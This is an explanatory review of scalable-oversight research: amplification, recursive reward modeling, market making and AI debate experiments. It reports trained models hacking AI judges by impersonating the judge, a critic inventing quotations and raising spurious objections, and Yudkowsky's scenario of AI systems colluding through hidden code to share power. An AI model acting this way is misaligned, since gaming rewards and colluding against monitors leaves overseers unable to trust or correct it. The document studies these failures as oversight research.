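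He thinks good intentions don't solve this. Suppose someone deep in the tree ignores the assigned question and sends back an urgent message for the person at the top. If the message is persuasive, people pass it upward, whether or not it is true. A big enough tree produces many such messages, and the ones that reach the top are those people are most inclined to repeat.

Wei Dai, though doubtful about HCH himself, thought Wentworth was too confident. Dai argued that economists attribute much of organizations' inefficiency to members wanting different things, and that organizations also have to economize on expensive staff. Copies of one person would share their goals, and extra copies to coordinate the others would be cheap. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

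Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, pointed to other differences. One model plays every role in the tree, so developers can design an elaborate procedure once and have every copy follow it. The tree can also be far larger than any company. If each agent asks two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a team of about 2¹⁰⁰ agents. Wentworth accepted the point about procedures but said researchers should then be testing such procedures on people. He did not count size as an advantage, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

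Wentworth had cited the relay experiment as confirmation, but Shah had predicted its outcome. Shah expected one hard puzzle to take more than 50 times as long in relay as alone, and remained optimistic about amplification anyway. Since both sides expected the result, it doesn't favor either one. Wentworth accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide some problems very well. His stronger argument is that a method that aligns AI systems by splitting up every problem has to work on nearly all of them, and one important problem that people can't split could be enough to make it fail.

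### How Christiano's own assessment changed

In the 2018 exchange, Christiano called Yudkowsky's objections "legitimate difficulties" and largely agreed with them, but he thought rival approaches would have to solve most of the same problems. He felt he was making steady progress. He had already become pessimistic about training a very large set of models to check one another, and more hopeful about looking inside models. Wentworth recalls Christiano telling him in 2019 that he would go back to more foundational research if Ought's experiments failed.

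Christiano had left OpenAI, where he had run the language model alignment team, and was working at the Alignment Research Center when Filan (2021) interviewed him that December. The center's report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which he wrote with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, came out the same month. It is about how to train a model to tell people what it knows when they can't check its answers. The model might learn to answer truthfully, or it might learn to say whatever a human observer would believe, and both behaviors could earn the same reward.

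The report considers using AI assistants to improve people's understanding until they can judge the answers, and describes a case where this fails. Training may give a model knowledge more efficiently than any human-style investigation could, so that even people with good assistants never learn enough to judge its answers. By 2021, then, Christiano was looking for a method that would work even where factored cognition doesn't. The case doesn't show that amplification would fail in practice, since the report deliberately focuses on the worst case.

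### Recursive reward modeling and OpenAI's experiments

The main objection to recursive reward modeling is that errors pass from one agent to the agents it helps train. If the first agent misses a certain kind of mistake while helping a person evaluate a second, the person will reward the second agent for making that mistake, and the second agent may then help evaluate a third. DeepMind's 2018 proposal included safeguards such as continued human feedback during training, reward models that flag uncertain judgments, and training on deliberately difficult cases. These should catch some errors, but they don't limit how far the rest can spread.

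Helpers might also cooperate with the model they are supposed to check. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky objects to all schemes that set AI systems against each other. He argues that sufficiently intelligent systems could make a deal. For example, one system could hide code in a design that would later share power between it and the system checking the design. This objection applies to debate and market making too. His version of the argument requires systems that can verify each other's commitments, which he says human-level systems can't do, so it doesn't rule out using these methods on earlier systems.

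The closest thing to a practical test came from OpenAI, where Leike had moved. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to summarize short passages, then to summarize the summaries until a single summary covered the whole book. OpenAI chose the task because people can't read an entire book every time they rate a summary. Readers who knew the books gave roughly 5% of the best model's summaries a 6 out of 7, about the average score for summaries written by people. A fixed rule divided each book, so nobody had to work out how to split the problem. Wentworth criticized this kind of experiment, in which researchers pick a task that is easy to split and split it themselves.

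OpenAI then turned to critiques, a simpler form of help that doesn't require splitting the task. Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to point out flaws in summaries, and people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. They also found signs that models could detect flaws they didn't mention, which a person relying on the critiques would miss.

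By 2024, OpenAI's reason for this work had become more immediate because ChatGPT's mistakes were getting too subtle for the people who rated its answers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticize code. On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it did so less often than the model alone. Both critique studies support the first step of recursive reward modeling, but neither built the long series of helpers in which errors could accumulate.

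Between the two critique studies, OpenAI also tried leaving the judge weak and testing how much a strong model could learn from its flawed supervision. People will be weak supervisors of superhuman systems, so to imitate this, Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a small model at about the level of GPT-2 in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). With a method that encouraged GPT-4 to stick to its own confident answers, it recovered nearly 80% of the gap between the weak model's performance and GPT-4's own best on a set of language tasks. It recovered much less when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, which is the job of a reward model.

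OpenAI set up a Superalignment team in 2023, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to pursue this kind of research. Both left in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. Leike went on to lead alignment research at Anthropic.

### Market making with language models

Market making has been tested the least. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) say in *From Competition to Coordination* that earlier work was mainly a toy implementation. They tested market making on 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families, using yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense and ethics. In each trial, one copy of a model gave a probability and its reasons, and a second copy of the same model offered an argument meant to move that probability as far as possible. The exchange ended after ten forecasts, or sooner if the last three lay within 0.2 of one another.

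The baseline was the first copy's answer before it received any arguments. The largest average gain for any model family was about 10 percentage points, for the Qwen models on questions about justice. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the average gains were 2.7 points for the GPT models, 5.0 for Llama and 6.1 for Qwen. But accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test. The largest GPT and Llama models mostly gained little or lost accuracy, though the largest Llama model gained 17 points on TruthfulQA.

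This leaves the main ideas of Hubinger's proposal untested. Gho and colleagues prompted existing models and didn't train any, so neither copy learned from a reward. The forecaster also revised its own answer instead of predicting the final belief of a separate judge. The experiment never had a model reconsider its answer without an opponent, so some of the gain may come from giving the model more chances to think. The stopping rule is also loose. It would count forecasts of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 as settled, even though 0.4 leans towards no and 0.6 towards yes.

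Gho and colleagues also report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but that debate produced larger gains over its own baseline in some configurations. Their main text doesn't include the debate scores or rules. No study seems to have compared the two methods after training models to use them.

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) is a theoretical paper that extends market making beyond forecasts. It starts from a problem with rewarding information for its immediate effect. Suppose a judge thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. One fact would raise that estimate to 40%, and a second would then lower it to 20%. An AI system that knows both facts would earn more by revealing only the first.

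Their mechanism gives rewards only after all the information is in. Copies of the same AI system take turns adding information, and after each turn the judge records what they would now decide. The process stops when no copy expects to gain by adding more. The judge then uses everything they have heard to estimate how much each copy's information improved the decision, and each copy receives that amount minus the cost of its information. The judge's decision can be a choice of any action, so the method isn't limited to probabilities. In equilibrium, the first copy offers the most valuable information that no later copy can profitably correct, and the others stay silent.

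Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that this can still give the wrong result. In their example, a judge chooses between two options, one worth 1 unit more than the other. A cheap piece of information points to the better option, another cheap piece appears to refute it, and the evidence that answers the refutation costs 100 units. Defending the truth costs more than the 1 unit at stake, so the first copy never mentions it. They hope to prove that the judge's loss can't exceed the cost of defending the right answer, but haven't yet done so. They have built a working server for a related market in information, but haven't used the reward mechanism to train a model.

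## Does debate help judges, and does training on it work?

Experiments on debate have tested whether judges pick the right answer more often after reading a debate, and whether training a model to win debates improves the answers it later gives without an opponent. Most of the evidence so far is about judges. Debate could help judges and still fail as a training method, because training gives debaters many thousands of chances to discover what fools the judge.

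### How researchers test debate

Oversight methods are meant for questions that people can't judge, but researchers need questions with known answers to test them. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed under the name sandwiching. Non-experts supervise a model that is better than they are at a task but worse than experts, who can check the result. Bowman and colleagues tested a simple method, in which people questioned a language model in conversation, and found that it worked "imperfectly but surprisingly well" on two sets of hard questions.

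Most debate experiments use an answer key instead of experts. Many also create the gap in ability artificially, by letting the debaters read a source that the judge cannot.

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. Experimenters usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. This imitates a bad case of ordinary training on human feedback, where a model has learned only to sound right. It also makes consultancy easy to beat, since half the time the judge hears only arguments for the wrong answer. A harder test is whether judges do better with debate than with no help.

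### From null results to mixed ones

The first experiments, at New York University, found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges one written argument for each of two answers to a question about a long text. The same group added counterarguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges, who could also look at the text for a few minutes, answered correctly about 72% of the time with the arguments and 75% without them. The university's first positive result came from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The judges couldn't see the text but could prolong the debate until they were satisfied, and most of the debaters came from the university's debate team. Judges were right 84%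 of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

Within months, AI debaters did better in a study by Khan, Hughes and colleagues. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used the same kind of hidden text and a tool that confirmed the debaters' quotations. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time after debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% unaided. For AI judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. But a judge who can't see the text may be benefiting from the quotations more than from the argument. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this at Google DeepMind with AI judges on nine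 tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but it clearly beat the unaided judge only where there was a hidden text. In math, logic and other tasks where everyone had the same information, its advantage over the unaided judge was small or absent.

### People as judges

Irving had expected the judge to be a weak point. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) described debate as an amplifier that makes judges less biased if they drop a bias once someone points it out, but more biased if they welcome arguments that flatter it. They suspected that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it. Nobody could tell from machine learning alone which side of the threshold people are on, so they called for social scientists to run experiments, with people playing the debaters while AI systems were still too weak to do so. Michael and colleagues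 later ran such experiments.

Two studies from October 2026 used AI debaters strong enough to test human judges directly. In Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology. About half of the 507 participants started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thought supersonic airliners had never existed might have to decide whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market or only funded exploratory research.

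The share of judges who chose the correct statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In a separate group that heard a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The consultancy group happened to start ten points higher, so the two groups ended only about nine points apart, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of small groups of judges and weighted each vote by confidence. Letting judges discuss the case after the debate added almost nothing.

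These debaters had no training in how to exploit a judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) examined what might happen if they did. One AI debater accused the culprit in a detective story and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four rhetorical devices: planting an idea early to influence how judges interpret what follows, logical fallacies, jargon, or length. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

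The devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This effect is measured from a neutral midpoint, so switching a device from one side to the other would change a side's chance of winning by about 17 points. Only 30% of the judges could say which side was using a device. Those judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges.

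The 8.6 points come from selected debates, not ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues kept only the rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models towards the device and none away from it. They also told the debaters which devices to use, and none of the four had a statistically significant effect by itself. Still, the selection partly resembles training, which also keeps whatever sways the judge, but over far more attempts.

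Judges in this experiment were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap could come from a bias toward the first speaker or from differences between the stories. The experiment used only four stories and kept the speaking order fixed within each, so the two where the truthful side spoke first may just have been easier.

The two studies are compatible, because people can learn from a debate between capable opponents and still have weaknesses that a debater could exploit. Liu and colleagues had no group that judged the stories without a debate, so we can't tell from their results whether judges would have done better on their own.

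### AI models as judges

During training, the judge will usually be an AI model, and results for AI judges are less consistent. Carro and colleagues found that when judges were not assigned beliefs in advance, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, left that of several other commercial models about the same, and lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. When they instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it.

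Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tried to find out what separates the successes from the failures. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a second copy criticized it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Nothing was hidden from the judge. The judge was scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right answers and recognizing wrong ones. Compared with consultancy, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and had no effect in the other two. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong answers.

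*When does debate help a weak judge?*, the June 2026 update, added math problems, and debate then beat consultancy in five of eight pairings. The table shows how the judge's score, out of 100, varied with what it had read.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Solution and its author's defense | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
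| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

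Judges did about as well with a single critique as with the full debate. In math, every judge did worse after hearing the author defend the solution, so some of debate's lead over consultancy there comes from reversing that effect. Debate beat consultancy for the gpt-oss pair, but that pair's judge did just as well with the solution alone.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. They admit that even their better judges may mostly be accepting a better-informed critic's verdict without checking it. A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that the critic was free to agree with the solution, which made the setup more like "a scaffolded grader" than a debate and left the adversarial case untested.

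### Training on debate

None of those experiments trained the debaters. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did so in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, using questions about a text the judge couldn't see, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. But they assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the experiment couldn't show whether training leads a model to choose better answers.

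Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition math. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) The model played both debaters:

1. Alice solves a problem and writes out her solution.
2. Bob, the same model with a different prompt, writes a short critique of it.
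3. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favor, and Bob gets the rest. If six votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

The judge stayed fixed during training and never saw the true answers. The baseline left out Bob and rewarded Alice for convincing the judge directly. The researchers also trained a model on the true answers, which gives a rough upper limit.

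On problems kept out of training, Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% in the baseline, which trained her on the judge's verdicts, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% when she was trained on the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on the true answers. The judge itself could solve only 66.7% of these problems. The 45% is rough because the 77.3% comes from a single run, and according to the paper, its statistics overstate how certain debate's lead over the baseline is.

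The two-point lead is small and matters less than what happened after the peak. In the baseline, the judge's approval kept rising while Alice's accuracy fell, because Alice had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With debate, Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak, and late in training she wasn't using these tricks. Developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that doesn't depend on stopping training at the right moment.

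This result required a word limit on Bob's critiques. In early runs without one, his critiques grew longer and longer, he won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all fixed this, though they also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle mistake properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. Developers could notice without an answer key that Bob was winning almost every debate, but they might miss a milder form of the same problem.

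Even under the limits, Bob did not become an honest critic. His prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but he was rewarded only when Alice lost, and late in training he rarely conceded. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but also quibbled over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by taking away its private reasoning and limiting its answers to under fifty words, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice rebut Bob made up for much of the judge's weakness, although her rebuttals relied on capital letters and accusations.

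A side experiment suggests why honesty wasn't more successful. The researchers trained Bob alone, with the true answers, to persuade the judge of the right verdict, whichever side it favored. Bob improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so being right was evidently not enough to persuade this judge.

### Why other training results differ

Two other projects from 2026 reached less favorable conclusions. In one, Wells and colleagues also trained a proposer and a critic on math problems with a weaker judge. As Kenton and colleagues describe the results, the proposer's answers improved, but judge hacking got worse because the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think this happened because the model could already solve most of the problems and the judge could already grade them, so the researchers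 had to handicap the model by shortening its reasoning. Google DeepMind used harder problems that left more to learn.

This explanation is plausible but untested, and the two projects' findings are more alike than it suggests. In both, the critic learned to fool the judge, and Google DeepMind got its good result after restricting what the critic could write.

The other project gives reason to doubt that the critic needs training. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment used a substitute for training that takes less compute. They sampled 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated what would happen if the solver and the critic each picked their most successful options. On programming problems, accuracy fell when the solver picked the solutions the judge liked best. Adding a critic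 prevented this, but picking the most damaging critiques was not clearly better than using a single ordinary critique.

Google DeepMind found the opposite in preliminary runs, where critics that didn't train alongside Alice gave results similar to the baseline or worse. The difference in method probably explains much of this disagreement. Picking the best of several samples can only find tricks that the model already sometimes uses on that particular problem, whereas training can develop a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge. Alice can also learn during training to beat a critic that never changes. Arcadia's researchers acknowledge this limitation, and say that their main experiments, which used 28 questions, can't settle whether optimizing the critic is useful.

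All of these training experiments used tasks whose answers a program or an answer key can check, so the researchers could measure accuracy. Debate is meant for tasks without such answers, like judging a research plan, where Kenton and colleagues expect a persuasive falsehood to be harder to tell from good reasoning. The debates were also very short, with one critique and at most a rebuttal or two. The theoretical results for debate depend on debaters dividing a long argument until they reach a step the judge can check, which they can't do in so few turns. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether obfuscated arguments would defeat a trained honest debater.

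### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic have said

Google DeepMind's researchers regard debate as a training method and are still working on it. In a post that accompanied the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that they expect developers to use each generation of AI systems to reward the next, because people can't read fast enough to judge task attempts that run to millions of words or more. People would design the rules of the debate and audit the results. Debate would be meant to keep the rewards accurate, so that models don't get away with small cheats and learn that cheating is acceptable in general.

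On this view, Bob is like a defense attorney and may even lie, since developers keep only Alice's first answer after training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton still consider his attempts to hack the judge one of the method's main drawbacks. They plan to work on this problem and on tasks without checkable answers. They also warn that debate assumes both players are trying to win, and that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. Neither the post nor the paper says that Google DeepMind uses debate to train the models it releases.

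Anthropic's published position dates from a progress update (Anthropic, 2023), which described a research agenda shared with New York University and built around two debaters arguing over a question with two possible answers. The update is evidence of what Anthropic was investigating then, but it doesn't establish the company's view in late 2026 or whether debate has any part in training Claude.
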